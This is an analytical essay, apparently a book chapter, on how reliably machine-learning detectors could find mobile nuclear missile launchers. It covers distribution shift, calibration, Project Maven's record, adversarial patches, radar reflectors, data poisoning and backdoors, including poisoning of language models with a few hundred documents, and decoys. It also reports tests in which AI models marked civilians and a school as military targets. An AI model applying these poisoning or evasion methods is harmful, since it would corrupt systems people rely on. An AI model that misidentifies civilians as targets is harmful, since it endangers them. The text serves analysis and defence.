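An agency that tests a detector on its own hidden lorries learns how well it detects those lorries, but in a war the vehicles and hiding places would be different, and there might be snow. Any such difference between a model's training data and the data it processes in use is called distribution shift. A model is brittle if a modest shift makes it perform much worse. American targeting software has proved brittle several times, against targets that were easier to see than a missile launcher under trees.

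### Learning the concrete

Training favours any pattern that separates launchers from other vehicles in the training images, even one that has nothing to do with launchers. If most of the labelled launchers are on concrete in their garrisons and most of the lorries are on roads, a network can do well by recognising concrete. It could also use shadows if the satellite passed over the garrisons in the morning and the roads in the afternoon.

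Imagine a very simple detector that looks for only two things, a long missile canister and a concrete surface. Each counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent, and training has produced this score:

*s* = 2 × canister + 4 × concrete − 3

The detector turns the score into a probability, *p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*)), and raises an alarm if *p* is above 50 per cent.

| Vehicle | Score | Stated probability of a launcher | Result |
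|---|---|---|---|
| Launcher on concrete | 3 | 95% | Correct alarm |
| Lorry on a road | −3 | 5% | Correctly ignored |
| Launcher on a forest track | −1 | 27% | Missed |
| Lorry on concrete | 1 | 73% | False alarm |

If the image collection shows launchers only on concrete and lorries only on roads, the detector can tell them apart by the surface alone and makes no mistakes in training. It also makes none in testing, because engineers usually take their test images from the same collection. It starts making mistakes when the launchers drive into the forest. Adding photographs of launchers on tracks and lorries on concrete would help, because the detector could no longer rely on the surface, but adding ten thousand more photographs of the same garrisons would not.

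Real networks have millions of weights, and none is labeled "concrete", so engineers must look for misleading cues indirectly. They can erase the vehicles from the images and see whether the network still gets the answers right, as radar researchers did with SARATR-X. They can also test the network on places or years absent from its training data.

WILDS, a set of public tests that Pang Wei Koh, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues released in 2021, includes one that uses satellite photographs of 62 kinds of building and land use. The researchers trained a network on photographs from before 2013 and tested it on photographs from 2016 onwards. On photographs from the training years, accuracy averaged about 60 per cent and was at least 58 per cent in every region. On the later photographs, the average fell to 53 per cent, and accuracy in Africa, the worst region, was only 32 per cent. An attacker who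 knew only the average would badly overestimate its chances against launchers in the worst region.

### Why the stated confidence stays high

A detector often does not become less confident in unfamiliar conditions, because it computes its confidence from the same score as its answer. In the table above, the lorry on concrete gets a 73 per cent probability of being a launcher because the misleading cue is present, and the formula does not check whether the training data included any lorries on concrete.

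Networks that choose among several classes can also assign a high probability to one of them when the object belongs to none. Suppose a network is trained to recognise only tanks, lorries and launchers. It computes a score for each and converts the three scores into probabilities that add up to 100 per cent. If the image shows a combine harvester, the network still divides the 100 per cent among the three classes, and one of them may get most of it.

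A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the vehicles it labels with 90 per cent confidence, it should label about 90 per cent correctly. Engineers check this on labelled test images. If the model is overconfident, they can correct it by dividing its scores by a constant, a method called temperature scaling.

For example, a stated confidence of 90 per cent means odds of nine to one, which gives a score of about 2.2, the natural logarithm of 9. If the model is right only 75 per cent of the time at that score, the odds should be three to one and the score about 1.1. Dividing every score by 2 corrects the error.

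The correction depends on how well the test images represent the field. If the same detector is right 25 per cent of the time in the field, its reported confidence will still be 75 per cent. A larger divisor would not fix this, because in a yes-or-no decision it brings the confidence closer to 50 per cent but never below it.

In 2019, Yaniv Ovadia, Emily Fertig and colleagues tested several ways of calibrating neural networks by showing them increasingly distorted images. Methods that did well on ordinary test images got worse as the distortion increased. Averaging the answers of several separately trained networks held up best in most comparisons, but it also got worse.

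### Noticing the unfamiliar

Another safeguard is to have the software detect when an input is unlike its training data. It can compare the network's internal description of a new image with those of the training images, and flag the new image if its description is far from all of them. It can also run several separately trained networks and flag images for which their outputs conflict. The software then withholds its answer or passes the flagged image to an analyst.

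A munition that declines to judge objects in unfamiliar surroundings protects civilian vehicles, such as combine harvesters, better than it helps the attacker. Suppose a country has 50 launchers, 10 of them in surroundings the detector has never seen. If the munition correctly declines to judge those 10, it avoids ten possible errors but can find at most 40 launchers.

Having people check the unfamiliar cases takes time. If the filter also flags 2 per cent of the 100,000 other vehicles, analysts have 2,000 extra images to check. At a minute per image, a team of twenty would need 100 minutes, during which a launcher can drive a long way.

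The filter may also fail to flag a launcher under a good camouflage net, because the image can look like ordinary forest, which is well represented in the detector's training data. The software would then reject the image with high confidence.

### A missile detector in 2021

The best-known military example of misplaced confidence is an experimental target-recognition program that looked for missiles. In December 2021, Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reported remarks about it by Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior intelligence officer in the US Air Force. The program first looked for a single surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor with a slanting view. It was then given data from a different sensor and had to look for several missiles from almost directly overhead.

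Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", but its stated confidence was 90 per cent. If both figures refer to individual identifications, a commander who received 100 of them would expect about ten to be wrong, but about 75 would be.

Simpson blamed the training data and argued that the Air Force should keep developing the technology. Missy Cummings, a former Navy aviator who studies autonomous systems, told Defense One that brittleness comes from having too many images from one vantage point and too few from others. A company developing driverless cars can send its cars out to collect the missing images, but an air force may have many overhead images of an opponent's missiles and very few from any other angle.

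The case is relevant because a counterforce detector would also be looking for surface-to-surface missiles. But it rests on an approximate figure from a general's spoken remarks, which did not include how many images the testers used. The testers also changed the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles together, so outsiders cannot tell which change lowered accuracy. The program is now five years old. The case is good evidence that a detector's stated confidence can differ from its accuracy, but it does not show how accurate a current missile detector would be.

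### Maven outside the desert

Maven has a longer record. Much of the public evidence comes from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who published a book on the project in 2026, so the accounts below are not fully independent, even though they appeared in different outlets.

The early models had learned from civilian pictures and could recognise bridal veils and the tiers of a wedding cake. On the battlefield they mistook trees for people, rocks for buildings and a cloud for a school bus, Manson said in Texas Public Radio's *The secret campaign within the Pentagon to bring AI into combat* (2026). Operators stopped using them. Later versions had some successes. One quickly spotted a farmer in a field that American forces were about to strike, while the people watching took about 40 seconds to do so.

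Published accuracy figures for Project Maven's early use seem to conflict. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a report of about 80 per cent accuracy a week after combat trials began. But Kraus (2026), reviewing Manson's book in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, writes that more than half of Maven's detections were wrong during its early use in Somalia. The figures might differ because they come from different places or versions of the system, or because they measure different things. For example, a detector that found 80 of 100 real objects and raised 100 false alarms would have a recall of 80 per cent, but 56 per cent of its detections would be wrong.

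The effect of a new environment is clearer. Once the models worked reasonably well in deserts, the military tried them in the Philippines, where the background was largely green and the objects were different. Manson told The Wire China that accuracy fell to 30 per cent or lower. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the models failed to recognise objects in snow. They also could not recognise tanks, or tell which had lost their turrets, so they were no use for assessing damage. Detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 per cent.

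At those rates, a search of the invented country would find between 5 and 15 of its 50 launchers, even if the sensors covered all of them.

The scores recovered after retraining. The Americans collected more satellite images, including pictures of the long line of Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv, and asked their contractors for better algorithms. In a podcast interview, *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson describes algorithms being retrained overnight, although she told The Wire China that the recovery as a whole took time. By May, according to Kraus, an American unit was frequently passing possible targets to Ukraine. It shared 70 on some days and 267 on its busiest. These counts show that the system had become useful, but they don't measure what share of the targets were real.

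Two tests compared software with people. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that in one, targeting algorithms alone reached 44 per cent precision, people about 85 per cent, and analysts using the software's cues on where to look more than 95 per cent. The other tested Maven, and Bloomberg reported the results in 2024. According to a summary, *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, Maven correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time and human analysts 84 per cent, and Maven did worse outside deserts. Even the analysts, at that rate, would miss eight launchers out of 50.

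All these figures are now out of date, and no comparable one seems to have replaced them. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 account from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes dramatic improvement since the Army's exercises of 2023–2024, but it measures only speed and staffing. About 20 people using Maven matched a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war.

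The most recent evidence on accuracy concerns ships. In 2023 the Americans began a large effort to collect images of Chinese vessels, and later showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff a model that could recognise a Chinese destroyer. Manson told The Wire China that accuracy was still lower than anyone would want, despite the enormous amount of data. On a boat with only one camera, a drop of ocean spray can interrupt tracking.

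Manson told Bateman that automatic target recognition on drones "has not been successful" either, partly because the software arrived late and was hard to fit to many kinds of drone. Some people in the military argue that weak recognition would be acceptable in a stretch of sea that civilian ships had left, where nearly anything afloat would be hostile. An attacker looking for launchers among 100,000 other vehicles could not make that assumption.

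### Do larger models lose less?

Models trained on huge collections of pictures and text learn from far more images of snow and forest than Maven's early algorithms did, so they should work better in new conditions, and to some extent they do. When researchers adapted versions of CLIP to the satellite photographs in WILDS, accuracy rose both on average and in the worst region, but a large gap between regions remained.

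Photographs taken on the ground provide stronger evidence. In *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested how well several models could work out where 6,000 photographs were taken. The median error was 37 kilometres for Claude Mythos Preview, 181 for Claude Opus 5 and 384 for the smaller Claude Sonnet 5. Results were similar on photographs newer than the models' training data, so the models were not simply remembering the pictures. Anthropic attributes the improvement from Opus to Mythos to better vision and more knowledge of the world.

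That kind of knowledge helps less with overhead images, where a vehicle may cover only a few dozen pixels. Inkawhich also found that general image models struggled with radar until they had further training. Still, the result suggests the broad claim that machine vision fails on anything new is out of date.

In a study published in November 2026, Vals, a San Francisco company that evaluates AI models, gave 14 models from eight developers images containing civilians and asked them to find military targets. The models regularly marked civilians, ambulances and surrendering soldiers as targets, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*. Nearly 400 of the simulations used drone images meant to resemble Ukraine. A second series showed people before and after a strike, and many models kept marking civilians even when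 they had clearly been wounded or killed.

The third experiment used real satellite images of part of southern Iran. The images included a school in Minab where a strike had killed more than 100 children on the first day of major American combat operations earlier that year. Vals asked each model 32 times to identify military objectives. Claude Opus 5.5 selected the school 22 times, and OpenAI's models never did. When Vals told the models that the task was a game, Opus 5.5 selected the school 23 times and three OpenAI models selected it 9, 11 and 13 times.

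The satellite images were the same in both versions, so poor recognition alone cannot explain the OpenAI models' original score of zero. The score probably reflected some tendency to withhold answers, which the game prompt weakened. The study therefore measured both how well the models recognised what was in the images and how readily they answered, and a weapons developer would try to remove any tendency to withhold answers. The study also showed that rewording a request can change what a model reports in an image, a weakness that older detectors did not have.

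The study is weaker evidence about military detectors. Vals used commercial models, had no access to some government versions and left out the human and legal checks that armed forces apply. It did not assess real-world targeting accuracy (EconoTimes, *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests*, 2026). The thirty-two school questions were all about the same school, so the results may not apply to other sites. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the scenarios broke the company's rules and that today's most advanced AI systems are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons.

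### When practice does not help

Some failures in the field come from difficult conditions rather than unfamiliar ones, and more training data may not fix them. In a simulation that helps separate these two causes, Anthropic asked AI models to write software to steer a small drone into a vehicle 300 to 450 metres away. The drone had a forward camera but no satellite navigation. A box marked the vehicle in the first frame, so the software did not have to find it.

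Each model had five trials of twelve launches in each of nine settings. After every launch, it received the camera footage and flight data and could rewrite its code, as a human engineer would between test flights. The table gives the share of launches that hit the vehicle in three of the settings. Kimi K3 is a Chinese model.

| Model that wrote the software | Parked, brightly coloured vehicle | Vehicle moving at road speed | Low-contrast vehicle |
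|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 80% | 47% | 8% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 70% | 20% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 53% | 17% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 15% | 1.6% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5% | 0% | 0% |

Nearly all of the models failed in low contrast, even though they could train in exactly those conditions. No model succeeded consistently when the vehicle was camouflaged, took evasive action or had parked decoys around it.

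A trained detector might do much better than code that a language model writes within twelve launches, and the whole experiment took place in a simulator. But the camera also limits detection. If a drab vehicle barely differs from the drab road around it, practice cannot provide the missing contrast, although a heat sensor might.

### Snow and mobilisation

Snow falls on the launchers' forests in peacetime too, so a patient attacker can photograph the same roads through several winters, at different times of day and with every sensor it owns. Manson told Texas Public Radio that algorithms tend to become less accurate over time, which is a similar problem. It arises because buildings, vehicles and sensors change after a model is trained. Regular retraining can deal with much of this, but it is expensive. One American contract just for labelling images is worth $700 million, according to The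 Wire China.

The war itself, by contrast, had produced the tanks without turrets. A nuclear state's missile brigades would also behave differently in a war, even if nobody in them had thought about machine learning. They would leave their garrisons, perhaps in smaller convoys, drive at night and park wherever there was cover. Traffic would also change, because civilians might flee or stay at home and the army would send out its own heavy lorries.

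Mobilisation alone could lower the detector's precision. Suppose it puts another 20,000 military lorries on the invented country's roads. These look more like launchers than civilian vehicles do, and the original detector mistakes 1 per cent of them for launchers. That adds 200 false alarms to the existing 100. Precision falls from 32 to 14 per cent (47.5 / 347.5), even though the launchers look the same and recall has not changed.

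An attacker can see some wartime behaviour in advance by watching exercises. It could also avoid the problem by striking in peacetime, as Pimpale suggests, while most launchers are still in the garrisons where the training photographs show them. If a long conventional war came first, the attacker might have weeks to collect new images and retrain its models, as the Americans did in 2022, but in a sudden crisis it would have hours.

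Time may not be enough to improve the models, however. The models in Ukraine improved after the Americans trained them on pictures of a long line of tanks in plain view on the road to Kyiv. Nobody can collect such pictures of launchers that stay under trees until someone has found them by other means.

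## Can an opponent deceive or corrupt the system?

Snow or unfamiliar traffic can confuse an attacker's detector by accident, but a state trying to save its nuclear forces would also try to confuse it deliberately. The state could put patterns on its launchers that make the detector misidentify them, tamper with the detector's training data, or deploy large numbers of decoys. Each method requires different knowledge and access.

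| Method | What the launchers' owner must know | What it must reach |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example, an input altered on purpose so that a model misreads it | The model, or enough to build a similar one | The launcher's surface or the ground beside it |
| Data poisoning, tampering with training data so that the finished model errs | How the attacker collects and labels its images | The training data, or the scenes the attacker photographs |
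| Decoys and camouflage | What the attacker's sensors can see | Its own launchers and territory |

In machine-learning papers, the "attacker" is whoever tries to fool the model. In counterforce, the defender does this, because the attacker owns the model.

### How small changes mislead a model

The standard definition of an adversarial example looks for the change δ that makes the model's error as large as possible, within a limit on the size of the change:

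maximise *L*(*f*(*x* + δ), *y*) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here *x* is the original image, *y* its correct label, *f* the model and *L* the measure of error used in training. The limit ε might restrict each pixel's change to at most 3 per cent of the range from black to white, which a person would hardly notice.

Finding δ uses much the same mathematics as training. Backpropagation can calculate how the error depends on each pixel as easily as on each weight. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the error, whereas making an adversarial example keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels to increase it.

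Small changes to an image can fool a detector because their effects add up across many pixels. Suppose a detector's score is a weighted sum of 10,000 pixel values between 0 and 1, and each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. The detector gives a launcher a score of 2.2, which means a probability of 90 per cent. Shifting every pixel by 0.03 in the harmful direction lowers the score by 3 (10,000 × 0.01 × 0.03) to −0.8, or 31 per cent, and the detector misses the launcher. Random noise of the same size would typically move the score by only 0.03, because most of the shifts would cancel out. A detector that works well with a noisy camera can therefore still fail against a calculated pattern. Real networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but they respond to small changes similarly enough for the same kind of attack to work.

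A missile brigade cannot edit the attacker's image files, so it would have to change the scene. Researchers do this with an adversarial patch, a printed pattern that covers a limited area but can use any colour the printer can produce. They compute the pattern using many simulated distances, angles and lighting conditions, so that it does not depend on one view. In 2018 Anish Athalye and colleagues applied this approach to a whole object, a 3D-printed turtle that an image classifier classified as a rifle.

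### Fooling a model that the defender has never seen

China would not have a copy of the American detector but might still be able to fool it, because an adversarial example made for one model often fools another. Researchers call this transfer. China could train its own substitute model and use it to compute the pattern.

Transfer probably works because networks trained for the same task learn the same patterns, including some that people do not see. Andrew Ilyas, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues tested this idea in 2019 on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. They altered each photograph slightly so that a network mistook it for a randomly chosen class, then labelled it as that class. A picture labelled "ship" might still look like a frog. A new network trained only on these pictures classified 63 per cent of ordinary photographs correctly, against 10 per cent for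 guessing. The alterations must therefore have contained real information about the classes, and any network that uses this information can be misled by it.

In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study for the US military, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) measured how much the defender gains from knowing the model. They trained a simple network that classified 73 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly, then altered the images using different amounts of knowledge about the network.

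| What the side altering the images knew | Accuracy after the alteration |
|---|---|
| The complete model | 8% |
| The training data and the network's design | 10% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| The network's design only | 15% |
| Neither | 18% |

Keeping the model secret helped surprisingly little. But the test was easy for the side altering the images, because it could change every pixel directly. Zhang and colleagues also suspect that CIFAR-10's uniformity made the stand-in model very similar to the real one. A state hiding launchers has excellent photographs of its own vehicles, but it does not know which vehicles the attacker's satellites and drones have recorded, or how well.

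### Printed patterns seen from above

In the best-known outdoor test, reported in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021), Du, Chen and colleagues put printed patches of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on car roofs, or laid strips on the ground around the cars. They filmed three cars from the tenth floor of a building, 40 metres up, and from a drone at 60 metres. They had trained the detector themselves and designed the patches with full knowledge of it.

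The detector's average score for a car fell by between 25 and 80 per cent. In one example the score dropped from 0.914 to 0.288, below the usual alarm threshold of 0.5. A 25 per cent drop would lower a score of 0.9 only to about 0.67, which would still raise an alarm.

The strips on the ground worked better than roof patches in computer tests but worse outdoors. Simulated rain, snow and fog also weakened the patches, and allowing for weather in the design did not help. Random patterns lowered scores by 22 to 51 per cent in computer tests, but the team did not try them outdoors, so some of the outdoor effect may have come simply from covering part of the car.

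Woo and Lee (2026) provide a clearer comparison in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*. They measured mean average precision, a score out of 100 that combines how many objects a detector finds, how many alarms are false and how well it locates each object. Adding a calculated roof patch to the images on a computer cut the score from 56 to 6, a loss of 50 points. A random patch of the same size cut it to 20, a loss of 36 points. Woo and Lee attribute the loss mainly to the calculated pattern, but their figures suggest that most of the loss from roof patches came from covering the roof. Their outdoor figures come from the 2021 car test, so they aren't a second field trial.

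Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, compared every calculated pattern with a control of the same size. They used only colours that their printer could produce and details that a camera could see from the air. In simulation, no detector did more than 2.6 percentage points worse with the calculated pattern than with the control. The patterns had a larger effect, up to 12 points, on some models that label an image pixel by pixel. The team found no effect when they printed the decals and photographed them from above. This is only weak evidence that printed decals fail, because the test could not rule out a success rate of up to 13.3 per cent, above the 12.1 per cent expected from simulation.

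### The Jeep in the desert

RAND's own outdoor test was closer to a military search. Zhang and colleagues drove a Jeep through desert and dense foliage while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). They used three detectors and assumed the Jeep's side knew everything about the detectors. Patches added digitally reduced detection almost to zero.

The printed patches worked only up to about 100 feet, above which the camera could not resolve the pattern. At 100 feet, they could make a detector report two objects instead of one Jeep. Two of the detectors had not been trained on desert scenes, however, and one often mistook the Jeep for a building even without a patch.

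Zhang and colleagues suggest that a patch would have to be at least the size of a football field to work at the distances at which real surveillance aircraft operate, which would make it useless to a launcher that has to keep moving. Small patterns are also hard to resolve in satellite images. In a photograph with half-metre pixels, the roof patch from the car test would cover about four pixels. A launcher 22 metres long would cover about 264, enough for only a coarse pattern.

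The patches would be easier to see from a munition's own camera close to the launcher. But a drone flying at 40 metres a second covers the last 60 metres in a second and a half, so a patch that works only at that range takes effect just before the drone arrives.

Video also gives a detector many chances to spot a vehicle. Zhang and colleagues calculate that even a pattern that fooled the detector in 99 per cent of frames would leave one correct detection every 3.3 seconds, at 30 frames a second. This assumes that errors in successive frames are independent. They usually aren't, because the frames look almost the same, so a good pattern might hide the vehicle for longer.

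Researchers are trying to remove some of the practical obstacles. In *Contextual adversarial attack against aerial detection in the physical world* (2023), Lian, Wang and colleagues put patterns around the target rather than on it, and report that the patterns worked well on several detectors. *ColorFD* (2026) describes a patch for overhead images that can be designed without access to the model's internals. However, the method uses the model's outputs to estimate which changes help, and a missile brigade would not see those outputs. *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) reports a success rate of 83.74 per cent for simulated fog on models other than the one used to design it, but nobody can arrange real fog in a chosen pattern.

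### Radar and radio

Deceiving a radar detector requires something that reflects or transmits radio waves, because paint does not show up on radar. The usual choice is a corner reflector, three metal plates at right angles that send a radar pulse back to its source. A reflector only a foot wide can produce a bright spot large enough to obscure nearby objects.

Zhang and colleagues simulated such reflectors on vehicles in radar scenes made from MSTAR images. The reflectors cut the detector's mean average precision from 57 to 32. Reflectors placed at random in the scene had no effect, and retraining the detector on images with reflectors restored its score to 56. RAND considers reflectors a poor way to hide a vehicle because the bright spot attracts attention. A very large reflector, or many small ones, might obscure the whole scene, but the team did not test this.

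More elaborate methods also remain untested in the field. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, calculated where to put four reflectors so that a radar model would misidentify a vehicle from directions the defender does not know in advance. In simulations where the defender knew the model, this succeeded 69.1 per cent of the time. They report that nobody has physically demonstrated such an attack on imaging radar. Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026), in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, designed a change to radar images that resembles electronic jamming, but claim only that it has potential for physical use.

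Ordinary jamming that feeds false echoes to the radar can fool human analysts as well as software, so RAND sees no reason for a defender to limit itself to signals that fool only a neural network.

The RAND team found something similar when it tested speaker-identification software, which could help an attacker listen for launcher crews. The software recognised 82 per cent of speakers in Mandarin recordings. A calculated disturbance reduced this to 70 per cent, but plain static reduced it to 56 per cent and recording at a lower sampling rate to 32 per cent. The calculated disturbance was also unreliable over the air.

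### How far RAND's conclusion goes

Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to US military systems "than academic research implies". They argue that these attacks require a lot of knowledge and are hard to deliver in practice, and that conventional tricks are often cheaper and more effective.

This is only partly good news for the attacker. The study covers attempts to hide objects, but not decoys or break-ins to the attacker's computers. The risk could also grow, according to the study. If conventional tricks work better, a defender will use those instead.

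RAND expects a model's owner to recover quickly after discovering a deceptive pattern, because engineers can retrain the model on examples of it. But a disarming strike happens only once, so retraining after the strike would be too late. The attacker would also see no sign that a pattern had hidden a launcher, and might discover the pattern only when the launcher fired.

### Training a model to resist

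The main technical defence is adversarial training. In 2017, Aleksander Madry and colleagues described it as a min-max problem:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of *L*(*f*_θ(*x* + δ), *y*) ]

The symbol θ stands for all the model's weights. The inner part finds the worst permitted change to each training image, and the outer part adjusts the weights so the model still gets the changed image right. If finding the worst change takes ten steps, training takes roughly ten times as much computing.

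Engineers measure robust accuracy, the share of images that a model still classifies correctly after a standard set of programs has altered them to fool it. An ordinary network scores close to zero. In 2024, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues at Livermore reached 74 per cent on CIFAR-10 with changes to each pixel limited to about 3 per cent, the best published result at the time. The same model classified about 94 per cent of unaltered images correctly. The team predicted that larger models and more data would raise robust accuracy to about 90 per cent at most. They predicted that people would also level off near 90 per cent, partly because some altered images no longer clearly show the original object.

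Larger photographs are harder to defend against such changes. Chang Liu, Yinpeng Dong and colleagues reported in 2023 that a strong model scored 79 per cent on unaltered ImageNet photographs, but about 60 per cent when they were altered by half the permitted amount. These tests do not include launchers, but a system with 74 per cent recall would miss 13 of the invented country's 50 launchers.

A high score also shows only that the known programs failed to find a harmful change. Certified methods prove that none exists within a given limit. In randomised smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen and colleagues analysed in 2019, the software adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes a majority vote. For a yes-or-no decision, no change smaller than *R* can reverse the result:

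*R* = σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

Here σ is the strength of the noise, *p* is the share of noisy copies that give the winning answer, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. If σ is 0.5 and *p* is 99 per cent, *R* is about 1.16. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, so turning one greyscale pixel from black to white is a change of size 1. The guarantee therefore covers a faint change across the whole image, but not a change as large as painting a roof.

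Other methods defend against patches directly. In work released in 2021, Chong Xiang and colleagues at Princeton proved that their system would classify 62 per cent of ImageNet photographs correctly whatever someone printed on a square patch covering 2 per cent of the image. No method can give this guarantee if the patch covers everything that makes the launcher recognisable.

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) notes that a real opponent has no reason to stay within these limits. It recommends designing the whole system, and the way people use it, so that a fooled model does less harm. For a weapon, this could mean never striking based on a single image.

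### False labels and hidden triggers

An opponent could tamper with the detector's training data instead of disguising the launcher. The simplest form of this data poisoning is a false label, such as marking a launcher in a training image as a lorry.

A detector learns from correct labels as well as false ones. If an opponent labels 10 per cent of the training images of a certain launcher as "lorry", a well-trained detector should still give that launcher a 90 per cent probability and raise an alarm. To push the probability below 50 per cent, the opponent would have to mislabel more than half of those images, which someone would probably notice.

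A hidden trigger, or backdoor, needs far fewer mislabelled images. The opponent adds training images of launchers that carry an unusual mark and labels them "lorry". The trained detector recognises ordinary launchers but ignores those with the mark. In 2017 Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg trained a road-sign classifier this way, and it read a stop sign with a yellow sticky note on it as a speed-limit sign. A few images are enough because correctly labelled images almost never contain the mark, so there is little to contradict the false labels.

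This may help explain a result on language models. Souly and colleagues found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) that whether the trigger works depends on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. In one experiment, adding up to 100 times as many clean examples made little difference. The models also kept their normal abilities when the trigger was absent, so ordinary tests would not have revealed the poisoning.

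In the largest training run, 250 poisoned documents, or 0.00016 per cent of the data, were enough, but 100 generally were not. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the trigger only made the models produce gibberish, and that more complicated behaviour might require more poisoned data.

Small amounts of poisoned data can compromise image models too. Nicholas Carlini and Andreas Terzis reported in 2021 that 300 poisoned pictures out of three million could plant a trigger in a model similar to CLIP. If a launcher detector behaved the same way, collecting millions more images would not dilute the poison much. No public experiment has tested this on a military detector.

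### Getting at the data

An opponent would have difficulty getting access to the training data. The United States collects its own satellite and drone images and stores many of them on classified networks. To plant false labels there, China would have to break into the network, recruit someone who works on the data or compromise a labelling contractor.

An intruder with that much access might skip poisoning and instead delete alarms or shut the system down. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) observes that ordinary cyber attacks on an AI system are often more practical than mathematical ones. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) calls strong cyber defence the first line of defence against many, and probably most, adversarial attacks, but warns that Air Force testing cannot cover every weakness.

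An opponent could more easily poison public data. Many detectors are built on a network already trained on internet pictures, and anyone can put pictures on the internet. Carlini and colleagues showed in 2023 that they could have controlled 0.01 per cent of a collection of 400 million web images for about $60, by buying expired web addresses that the collection still pointed to. The effect of the poisoned images would have to survive further training on military images, which is uncertain.

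The defender also controls how its launchers look to satellites. If they always had a bright stripe in peacetime, the attacker's analysts would label them correctly, but the detector might come to rely on the stripe. The crews could then remove it in a war, and the detector might miss the launchers. The defender could do this without breaking into the attacker's systems. However, the attacker may have older photographs or use radar, neither of which would show the stripe, and the defender could not check whether the trick had worked.

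### Finding the poison

To guard against tampering, an agency can record which sensor took each image, who labelled it and who has changed it since. It can also store a digital fingerprint of each image to reveal later edits, and have a second team label a random sample. These measures would expose many false labels but not a staged scene, such as a launcher marked with a stripe, because the photograph would be genuine.

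Software can also look for poisoned examples. One such filter, *TraceGuard* (2026), is based on the idea that a small set of poisoned examples must push the model strongly towards the same false behaviour, because the clean data far outnumber them. If the opponent needs a total push of κ and plants *n* examples, each must contribute κ/*n* on average. With fewer examples, each must push harder, which may leave a common trace that the filter can detect.

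Even so, an agency cannot be sure that it has found everything. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology reviewed the available defences in January 2024 and, according to a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, found a lack of "robust assurances" that they fully mitigate the risks.

### Attacking one's own system

An agency can learn more if a red team, a group that plays the opponent, tries to break the system. The Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has funded two relevant research programmes. The first, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception, began around 2020 and worked on general defences and tools for testing them.

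The newer programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), aims to build a red team for military AI. DARPA says that researchers have confirmed the risks of poisoning and patches in theory, but usually under far more controlled conditions than a battlefield. It says the risks "remain largely unknown", partly because the military has little ability to test the systems it has already deployed. Nathaniel Bastian, the Army officer who manages SABER, made the same point in DARPA's announcement and said he wanted to know how an adversary might combine several methods.

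DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) says that the red team will receive different amounts of information about the target system, to show how much access matters. The test vehicles carry more than one kind of sensor, including colour and thermal cameras on a drone, and the team must consider effects on several of them. It may use both computer intrusion and physical objects.

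### Decoys and nets

Decoys and camouflage work without any knowledge of the model because they change what the sensor records. If a decoy and a launcher produce the same image, the model must give the same answer for both, however engineers trained it, because its answer depends only on its input. A good camouflage net makes a launcher look like the surrounding trees.

The defender does need to know about the sensor. A painted wooden launcher may look right in a photograph but lack an engine's heat and return the wrong radar echo. A net that blends into the forest in visible light may do little against a heat camera. The defender can test these physical effects on its own launchers, but it can't test whether a pattern would fool the attacker's secret network.

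Suppose the invented country adds 200 decoys that the detector cannot distinguish from its 50 launchers. The attacker might then add a check that rejects 90 per cent of the decoys but also wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the real launchers.

| Situation | Launchers marked | Decoys marked | Other false alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys | 47.5 | 0 | 100 | 32% |
| 200 decoys | 47.5 | 190 | 100 | 14% |
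| 200 decoys and the extra check | 45.1 | 19 | 100 | 27% |

With 100 munitions and no way to tell the alarms apart, the attacker would hit about 32 launchers without the decoys and 14 with them. The extra check restores most of the precision, but every real launcher it rejects survives. If errors are independent, the check lowers the chance of marking all 50 launchers from 8 to 0.6 per cent. It would be well worth having to limit damage, but it makes a disarming strike even less likely to succeed.

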